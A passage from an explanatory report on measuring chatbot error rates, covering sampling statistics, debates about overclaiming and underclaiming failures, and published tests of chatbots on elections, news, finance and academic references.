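Trends are somewhat safer to interpret if reporting habits stay the same. Charlotin's count of new court decisions about invented citations fell by about a fifth between the first and third quarters of 2026. If people used chatbots for more filings over that period, the rate per chatbot-assisted filing fell even more. But if judges became less inclined to write about invented citations, some of the fall came from that change rather than from better filings.

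The company that runs the system usually has the missing number. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends working with those companies to get audit data, including records of errors that someone caught before they did harm.

### What a random sample adds

Suppose a company picks 200 of last month's answers at random and experts find that 30 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 15%. By chance, the sample may contain a larger or smaller share of errors than the whole month, so statisticians also give an interval. A common 95% interval contains every rate $p$ that satisfies

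$$|0.15 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}}$$

which here means about 11% to 21%. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The width depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many answers the chatbot gave that month, so 200 answers are about as informative for a billion as for a million.

Finding no errors in a sample of answers doesn't prove that a chatbot makes none. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 correct answers in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. No errors in 300 answers therefore puts the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a chatbot is wrong less than once in 10,000 answers would require checking about 30,000 answers and finding no errors.

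People have quoted both a count and a rate for errors in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. The New York Times had a start-up called Oumi test the answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% were right with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. The Times article, which The Star reprinted as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), presents the same result as tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The count sounds much worse than "nine out of ten", but it comes from multiplying the error rate by more than 5 trillion searches a year.

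TechSpot puts the number of wrong answers at more than 57 million an hour. That is a tenth of all Google searches, so the calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. It also assumes that Oumi's questions, which came from SimpleQA, were typical of what people type into Google. With 4,326 questions, the margin of error from chance on the 91% accuracy figure is less than one percentage point either way, but that margin doesn't cover the difference between the two kinds of question. Oumi also used AI tools to grade the answers, and Google said the study had "serious holes". Other questions can give very different results. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly.

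### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned language technology researchers against making systems look less capable than they are. Bowman agreed that hype was a real problem but thought efforts to fight it often went too far. The paper predates ChatGPT, but the mistakes it describes are easy to make with a list of chatbot failures.

One mistake is to cite the failures of old systems as if they applied to new ones. In 2017 Jia and Liang fooled leading systems, but not people, by adding text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Later papers cited this as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman compared the best system from Jia and Liang's study with two newer ones. The scores are out of 100 and measure how closely an answer matches the expected words. The last two columns give the results on two altered versions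 of the test.

| System | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered version A | Altered version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

XLNet still had the weakness, losing 12 to 20 points on the altered tests. But it missed a perfect score by only about half as much as ReasoNet had two years earlier. All three systems are now only of historical interest.

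People keep citing outdated failures partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman took ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019. On a set of questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. Readers of the research literature may therefore compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. An old failure is still a good reason to test a new model for the same weakness, because some weaknesses persist, as the invented expansions of "PGGB" showed in November 2025.

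People also mistake claims about concepts for claims about performance. The linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition, a system could translate perfectly without grasping meaning, so the argument doesn't predict how well a system will translate or answer questions. Other researchers still cited it as evidence that models perform badly. People make a similar mistake when they argue that a chatbot must often be wrong because it only predicts words.

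Bowman also criticises test sets built from failures. If an examiner kept only the questions a student had got wrong, the student would score zero on the resulting exam, however good they were. In the slides for *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman points out that one could make a human score 0% the same way, since even careful people make mistakes or disagree with the answer key. Models similar to the one that failed would also do badly. If someone turned Borji's archive into an exam, the ChatGPT of early 2023 would score close to zero by design, and a sensible person might also get the question about the birds and the branch wrong.

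Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was meant to trick it. The failures in Borji's archive came from an early ChatGPT that is far behind current models, and some of the puzzles were probably meant to expose its weaknesses. There is no matching rule for successes because developers usually repeat successful tests on the next generation of models, while few people repeat failed ones.

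Exaggerating failures can also harm the critics' cause. Bowman argues that a company that finds a system effective for its purposes has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't work. The company may then ignore those researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

### What a catalogue proves

A single false answer refutes the claim that a system is never wrong. If a company advertises that its legal research tool never invents cases, one invented case disproves the claim. How long the critic searched for that case doesn't matter, because the company's claim covered every answer.

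Catalogues also show that chatbots can fail on easy questions. When a person writes a fluent essay, others can safely assume that they know which letters are in the words they used. ChatGPT could write such an essay, but it claimed that there was an "o" in "strengths". A user who has seen a chatbot solve a hard problem therefore can't infer that it will get an easy one right, as they might with a person. This doesn't mean that a model's abilities are unrelated, since a model that improves at mathematics may well improve at programming too.

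An entry in a list of failures can also be the starting point for a measurement. DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are good evidence that it nearly always got that question wrong, but not that it did so on other questions. Bowman suggests using collected failures to decide what to study, then paying careful workers to gather a representative sample of questions on that topic.

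### Why good past scores are not a guarantee

A random sample avoids the selection bias of a catalogue, but it covers only answers that the chatbot has already given. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning models, which include language models. Duede argues that reasoning only from past success, which he calls "brute inductive", is not enough. Rathkopf calls the approach "brute inductivism" and objects that it turns the theory of scientific knowledge into an accounting exercise.

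Duede argues that the record of deep learning as a whole is a poor guide to a particular model, partly because nobody knows how many failed models scientists have discarded. The published record is therefore biased towards successes, the opposite of the bias in a catalogue of failures. A model's own test score is better evidence, but models with equally good scores can behave very differently in use, and rare cases may be too varied for any test to include most of them. Nobody can yet inspect the workings of such a model well enough to predict where it will fail.

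Even a fair sample can miss rare failures. Suppose one question in 1,000 is of a kind that a chatbot always gets wrong. The chance that a random sample of 300 questions includes none of them is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. The chatbot would then probably pass the test without an error, and a tester who concluded that its error rate was below 1% would be correct. But someone who asked the rare kind of question would get a wrong answer every time.

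Grote and colleagues explain that a test score supports a prediction only if the test questions are a random sample from the same population as future questions and nobody has used them to choose the model. If a developer tries 20 versions on one set of questions and keeps the best, that version's score will probably be too high. Conditions can also change after a fair test. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had the disease. A model may also have learned a shortcut, such as classifying diseases by the notes in the margins of medical images, which fails in a hospital that doesn't write such notes.

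A chatbot's developer may replace the model without changing the product's name, and users may begin to ask harder questions after getting good answers to easy ones. A company can catch some of these changes by drawing a new sample every month, but only after they happen.

This objection also applies to records of failure, since a model that failed last year may have a much better successor. Nor does the objection show that a model with a good record is unreliable. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but that a track record can't be the whole justification. Rathkopf looks for the rest of the justification in the procedure around the model, including the checks scientists make on its output. This approach builds on a theory called computational reliabilism.

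### Reliable enough for what

No single error rate separates reliable chatbots from unreliable ones. Grote and colleagues note that the loss of accuracy people can accept depends on how costly errors are. Suppose a person gains $B$ by acting on a right answer and loses $L$ by acting on a wrong one, both compared with what would have happened without the chatbot. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected gain from acting on it without checking is

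$$pB - (1-p)L$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

This is the same calculation that lies behind Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule for benchmarks.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to find a setting in a spreadsheet program. A right answer saves ten minutes of searching, and a wrong one wastes two minutes in the wrong menu. Asking saves time on average if the chatbot is right more than 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%, of the time. A chatbot that was right half the time would save the person an average of four minutes per question.

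The parent who wants to know a baby's dose could phone a pharmacist instead. A right answer from the chatbot saves a phone call, but a wrong one could injure the child. If the parent considers the injury 10,000 times as bad as the call, the threshold is 10,000/10,001, slightly above 99.99%. Even the imaginary chatbot that is wrong once in 10,000 answers would fall just short of it, so the parent would be right to call.

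The relevant $p$ is the chance that this particular answer is right, given everything the person knows about the question. In the earlier example, the chatbot was right about 96% of doses overall but only 70% of doses for babies. The parent knows the question is about a baby and should therefore use 70%.

The threshold also depends on what the person would do without the chatbot. The calculation above assumes that the pharmacist is available and always right. If the parent couldn't reach anyone and the child needed the medicine, a right answer would be worth far more than a saved phone call. If it were worth 100 calls, the threshold would fall to about 99%, which is still far above 70%. Many of the people in Charlotin's database who represented themselves in court couldn't get a lawyer. A chatbot that is a poor substitute for a lawyer may be better than guessing, but it may be worse than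 filing a short, plain statement with no citations.

Comparisons with people also depend on the range of questions. Buijsman cites research on a simple model that predicted house prices better than people did for the types of houses in its training data, but worse for other types. Users who didn't know how the model worked relied on it more for those other types, where their own estimates would have been better.

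## How often chatbots are wrong in measured use

Researchers have tested chatbots on elections, news, money, academic references and general knowledge. The failure rates published since autumn 2025 range from zero to well over half. Some of that variation reflects real differences between products and topics. The rest comes from what the researchers counted as a failure and which answers they included in the total.

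### General knowledge

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 480. Its 20 errors are 2% of all the questions, 3.8% of the 520 it attempted, and 4% of the 500 it didn't answer correctly. The first figure is the chance of getting a false answer, which is useful to someone deciding whether to ask a question, while the second is useful to someone who already has an answer. The third measures the chatbot's tendency to guess when it lacks the right answer.

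In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by a company that compares AI models, "hallucination rate" means the third figure:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions". This is the share of wrong answers among the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, which is easy to mistake for the share among all questions. Voss also reported that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% applied to no more than 55% of them, and wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the whole test.

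A high hallucination rate can be just as misleading, because it measures wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model didn't get right. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions. Those made up about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. If it got 5% of the questions right, it was wrong on 7.6%, and about 60% of the answers it gave were false, compared with about 13% for Fable. Someone who chose a model by hallucination rate alone could end up with one that answers very few questions correctly.

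*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that the models had memorised the published answers.

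Other tests count claims instead of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports hallucination rates from 0.8% to 37.7% across seven OpenAI models and three sets of prompts that call for long answers, with web browsing switched off. Even a low rate per claim can mean many flawed answers. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance ($1 - 0.98^{20}$) of containing at least one false claim.

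Error rates vary even more between models when the questions are about things that don't exist. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. The strongest models gave a moderately or extensively invented description for at most one name, while the weakest did so for about 130. When the researchers also counted limited answers as partial hallucinations, the worst result rose from about 65% to 92%.

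### Voting information

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several large tests of chatbots. For the latest, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the company Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, averaging about ten citations each.

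In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate statement (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The errors in 5.9% of all the answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. More than half of the faulty answers therefore probably wouldn't have stopped anyone from voting.

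Error rates varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were false or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes Claude giving registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

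The Washington Post asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't name the address's congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed two candidates for state office in Wyoming as rivals for the US Senate.

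Out of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 41 named the right one and 11 named the wrong one. The error rate is 11% of all guides or 22% of those that named a district, and 59% of guides failed to give the voter the right district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) has "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under its headline, but that figure counts only the guides that named no district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one.

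In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation and extremism, put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states to six models with web search on (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Of the 900 answers in English, 29% had a fault, with 16% incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, did so 61% to 66% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

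De la Fuente and colleagues estimate that 12% of the English answers could have seriously misled voters, counting only the outdated and inaccurate ones. That may be too low, because they define an incomplete answer as one that is correct at its core but leaves out a required step, which could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Gardner reports that, for the same voting questions, 32% of Spanish responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Depending on the product, a Spanish-speaking voter may therefore get a worse answer or none.

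The lowest error rate comes from *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers by States United, a group that works on election administration. In January and February 2026, its researchers checked 402 responses about voting in three states and found no factual errors. But nearly 89% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left someone out. Google also began replacing its written summaries with lists of links during the test. All 79 responses in one of the three test conditions were lists of links, as were a substantial share in another. Such lists contain hardly any claims, so the zero error rate partly reflects answers with nothing to check.

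### News and public affairs

In autumn 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

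Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of 12,542 answers from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The 3,136 prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer questions. Many of the mistakes were small errors in precise details, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

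Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to show that Claude made many more errors than ChatGPT, but not to establish that ChatGPT's error rate was 9% rather than, say, 5% or 14%.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of chatbot answers about elections had a serious flaw, which could be a factual error, political bias, or poor choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

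For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers. That figure includes problems with sourcing, missing context, editorialising and mixing opinion with fact as well as inaccuracy, so the share of answers containing a false statement could be much lower.

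### Money, law and references

The 57% failure rate for financial questions comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI tools to financial advisers and so has an interest in the result. According to Randall, Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, and left one retired model out of the headline figure. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required.

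Under such a standard, many answers fail even when most of their content is right. If an answer needs five items and the chatbot gets each right 90% of the time, the answer passes 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). With ten items, it passes 35% of the time. This may help explain why the average pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions but only 12% on multi-part problems with interacting tax rules.

More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated rules for 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. The overall failure rate of 57% matters to someone who needs a complete pension plan, since a missing deadline can be as expensive as a wrong one. But it doesn't mean that chatbots state falsehoods about money more often than not.

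Paid models also failed less often than free ones, 49% of the time compared with 63%. The best model, Anthropic's paid Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time, while the company's free Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%.

Some testers of legal AI now give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis applies this rule in its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. The version has 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Lawyers face a similar standard when they file a brief, since one invented case can outweigh twenty real ones.

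Researchers at Deakin University in Australia asked ChatGPT to write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports that ChatGPT invented 35 of the 176 references, or about 20%. Another 64 cited real papers but had mistakes such as a wrong date or page number, and the remaining 77 were fully correct. The headline that ChatGPT "Fabricates References More Than Half the Time" is based on a 56% figure that counts both the invented references and the real ones with mistakes. Readers can usually still find a real paper cited with the wrong page number, unlike an invented one.

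The invented references were hard to recognise. ChatGPT supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier for a publication, for more than 94% of them. Of these DOIs, 64% led to a real paper on an unrelated subject, so checking that the link worked would have exposed only about a third of the fakes with a DOI.

### The results in one table

The table lists the main results, with the newest tests first. Where a study covered several products, the figure is an average unless the table names a single product. The entry for The Decoder refers to the test of Google's AI Overviews that the start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times.

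| Source | Tested | Size | Web search | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Up to 6,000 questions | No | Wrong answer | About 12% of all questions |
| Gardner | Seven products, October 2026 | Sample from a collection of 151,872 answers | Yes | Outdated or inaccurate statement about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots, October 2026 | Over 3,000 voter guides | Yes | Wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named one |
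| Randall | 17 models, September 2026 | 121 questions, five times each | Not given | Any required item wrong or missing | 57% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, June 2026 | 900 answers in English | Yes | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer | 29% |
| Forum AI | Four chatbots, spring 2026 | 12,542 answers | Yes | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| The Decoder | Google's AI Overviews, February 2026 | 4,326 questions | Yes | Wrong answer | 9% |
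| States United | ChatGPT and Google, early 2026 | 402 responses | Yes | Factual error | 0% |
| Mallett | ChatGPT, 2025 | 176 references | Not given | Invented or faulty reference | 56% (20% invented) |
| EBU | Four assistants, 2025 | 22 broadcasters, 14 languages | Yes | Misrepresentation of the news | 45% |

The last column can't be read as a ranking. ChatGPT's error rate was 0% in the States United test in early 2026, about 9% in Forum AI's, 11% in de la Fuente and colleagues' test in June and about 10% in Gardner's October sample. It didn't get worse after February. The States United researchers counted only false statements and asked about three states, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues also counted omissions and chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. The last three figures are close partly by coincidence, because each test defined failure differently.

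Claude's results vary even more. It did badly in all three tests of election questions that reported separate results for it, but Anthropic's models came first in Saturn's financial test and in AA-Omniscience. One likely reason is that "Claude" covers models of very different ability. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the free version, while the winners in the other two tests were larger models. Haiku and Opus, both Claude models, also got very different results in Saturn's test. A test of the free version is more useful to someone who uses a free chatbot.

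### Asking the same question again

Suppose two chatbots each give correct answers 60% of the time. The first always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is right on 60 questions out of 100 and wrong on the other 40, and asking again won't reveal which. The second has a 60% chance of being right each time, whatever the question. A person who asks it the same question twice will get one right and one wrong answer 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and can tell from the conflict that something is wrong.

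Asking each question once isn't enough to tell these chatbots apart. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they warn that their results are a snapshot, not a stable measure of the gaps between models. Full Fact repeated its questions daily, which can reveal the differences. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

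Repeating questions doesn't make up for having few of them. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks yields 1,540 answers per model, but they cover only 22 subjects. A model with an outdated figure for one benefit may repeat it 70 times, and those 70 errors wouldn't show whether it is wrong about other benefits.

An average can also hide a few very bad answers. Researchers at the Open Data Institute in London tested models on questions about British public services and found extremely high variance, with a "long tail" of poor answers. When they gave the models examples to follow, the answers became shorter and less accurate. Shorter answers therefore aren't reliably more accurate, even though they contain fewer claims that could be false.

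### What web search changes

Search seems to help considerably with short factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, apparently without search, it answered 71% correctly and 28% incorrectly. In the same month, Google's AI Overviews, which draw on search results and were then using Gemini 3, answered 91% correctly. The comparison is rough because the two teams graded answers differently and Google may have used another version of Gemini 3. But grading alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference.

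Oumi's staff also checked whether the pages that Google linked to supported the AI Overviews. The Decoder reports that the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2, and 56% after the change to Gemini 3. So the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

These figures are also easy to misquote. States United describes the 37% and 56% as "error rates", although they are shares of the correct answers. Oumi announced that half of AI Overviews were "untrustworthy", which is defensible if it means readers can't verify them from the links, but not if it means they are false.

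Searching the web can also introduce errors that the model would not have made by itself. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the mistakes in the voter guides to websites that other people had made with AI. One such site, myvotega.com, put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. The man who runs the site, who described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources for Google's AI Overviews. Forum AI found that about 15% of news answers cited a state-controlled foreign outlet, and that Claude had cited a Chinese tabloid when asked what form of government the United States has.

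Good sources don't guarantee an accurate answer. In Forum AI's test, Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained an error. One answer attributed two remarks by the politician Adelita Grijalva to Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. The source, an NPR article, had the right name, so the error didn't come from there. De la Fuente and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between the kinds of source a model cited and the accuracy of its answers. Although search was switched on throughout their study, 20% of DeepSeek's English answers relied on information from past elections.

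### Whether error rates are falling

Repeated tests mostly show improvement. The error rate for Google's AI Overviews fell from 15% to 9% between October 2025 and February 2026. In States United's tests, 6.9% of Google's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors in September and October 2025, and none did in early 2026. The later round covered only three of the original six states, and Google returned lists of links in place of some answers, but neither change affects what ChatGPT said about those three states.

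The largest change is in how often models guess. In November 2025, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. An Artificial Analysis ranking from the following year put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%. It answered wrongly on 88% of the remaining 44%, or nearly 39% of all questions. A year after Gemini 3 Pro's launch, Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 2.3%. The highest accuracy of any model rose from 57% to 79% between that ranking and November 2026. Artificial Analysis made the test harder during that time, which lowered most models' scores, so the change in questions can't explain the gains.

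Kalai and colleagues argued that models can learn to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon is the best evidence so far for this. It also shows that a developer can greatly reduce false answers without first making a model that can answer nearly every question correctly.

Chatbots did worse over time in one repeated test. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, questions ten leading chatbots every month about false claims in the news. The share of answers that spread the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. The questions differed because the topics change with the news, but the increase is too large to ignore. By contrast, de la Fuente and colleagues found in June 2026 that no model endorsed a misleading claim about elections more than 4% of the time. Their prompts concerned long-running controversies, such as voting by noncitizens,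 which fact-checkers have covered extensively. A chatbot that searches for a false story from last week may find no published correction.

Fortune (2024) reported that, in early 2024, workshop participants rated more than half of the answers five models gave to basic election questions as inaccurate. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are long out of date. No later test used the same questions and graders, so comparing this result with newer ones gives only a rough idea of how much has changed, rather than a rate of improvement.

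### Test questions and ordinary questions

Test questions differ from ordinary ones in ways that both raise and lower the error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues selected states with new or disputed voting rules, where mistakes were more likely than in the country as a whole. The Post asked for every race at an address, which gave a chatbot dozens of chances to make a mistake, while a voter who only wants to know when the polls close needs one fact. The consumer organisation Which? tested chatbots on money questions and found that they did better on simple ones with answers that were easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth.

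Testers usually write clear questions with correct assumptions, but real users sometimes build a mistake into the question, and tests can miss the errors that result. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, describes asking ChatGPT how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance, which is the amount a British saver can put into a tax-free account each year, was £20,000. ChatGPT didn't correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

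Testers also tend to ask one question in a fresh conversation, while users ask follow-up questions and may have given the chatbot personal details in earlier chats. De la Fuente and colleagues sent their prompts to five of the six models through the interface for software developers, which may lack safeguards that the companies add to their public apps. A voter using the app might therefore have received a better answer.

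Gardner's questions, drawn from a search engine's autocomplete, are closer to what people type, but people may ask a chatbot different questions, especially ones that need several sentences of explanation. It is also unclear how many people ask chatbots about elections. Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American voters said they had done so, while Schaul and Duncan cite another in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The second figure may include people who read an AI summary above their search results.

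The companies could settle much of this by publishing error rates for random samples of real questions, with separate results for health, money, law and other subjects. Until they do, the best estimate for a given use comes from the test that most resembles it. For factual questions with short answers available on the web, that estimate is that Google's AI Overviews were wrong roughly one time in ten in early 2026. For complicated tax questions, Saturn's results suggest that even the best model will omit something important or get it wrong about two times in three.

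## Whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones

Two people who use the same chatbot can end up with very different numbers of false beliefs. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person who believes every answer will be wrong one time in ten. Someone who looks up the answers that seem doubtful may do much better, provided those tend to be the wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. It hedges on 15 of the 100, with a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but", and 6 of those 15 are wrong. The error rate is therefore 40% among the hedged answers and 4.7% (4 of 85) among the unhedged ones. The table shows how four readers would do, assuming that checking an answer always reveals the truth.

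| What the reader does | Answers checked | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Ignores the hedged answers and believes the rest | 0 | 81 | 4 |
| Checks the hedged answers and believes the rest | 15 | 96 | 4 |
| Checks 15 answers at random and believes the rest | 15 | 91.5 on average | 8.5 on average |

The hedges help because the chatbot attaches them to 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. If it hedged on 15 answers at random, the error rate among the unhedged answers would stay at about 10%. Premise 3, that users cannot tell wrong answers from right ones, means that they get no useful signal of this kind from either the chatbot or their own judgement.

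In Current Opinion in Psychology, Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed research on how people deal with hallucinated advice. According to Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, they separate three things that researchers often confuse. Scepticism is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking. Verification is using other sources to check it, and reliance is using the answer in a decision. A traveller may doubt a chatbot's train time but be too rushed to look it up, and go to the platform anyway. An editor may look up every date out of habit without doubting any of them. Asking people in an experiment how accurate an answer seems measures their scepticism, but not whether they would have checked the answer or acted on it.

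### Judging an answer by reading it

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. The team included researchers from the University of Copenhagen and from Meta, which has its own chatbot. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, and had to view it for at least 30 seconds. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure.

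Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, gave the acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, and gave the drug's starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant shown a correct answer would give a higher rating than a random participant shown a wrong one about 55% of the time. If correctness made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

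The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Before they did, a person who had seen a correct answer trusted the chatbot more than a person who had seen a wrong one about 52% of the time, by the same calculation. Afterwards, this rose to 91%. Participants evidently cared whether the answer was correct but could barely tell by reading it.

A careful reader could have caught the physics error, because accelerating a 2 kg block at 8 metres per second squared takes a force of 16 newtons, not 4. But nothing in the text shows that 500 mg of the drug is too much, so a reader has to know the correct dose already or look it up.

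Participants were warier of the medical answers. Those who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence rated their accuracy 3.60 on average, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. But Warren and colleagues found no sign that these participants were better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones, and their caution lowered their belief in the correct dose about as much as in the dangerous one.

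The experiment used only three questions, with one wrong answer to each, so it can't show how easy chatbots' errors are to spot in general. Participants also didn't have to act on the answers, which Warren and colleagues acknowledge gave them less reason to study them. Someone about to take the tablets would probably read the answer more carefully, but couldn't work out the right dose from careful reading alone.

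### Friendly answers and persuasive ones

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes false answers more believable. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received incorrect information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the more conversational answers more credible, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

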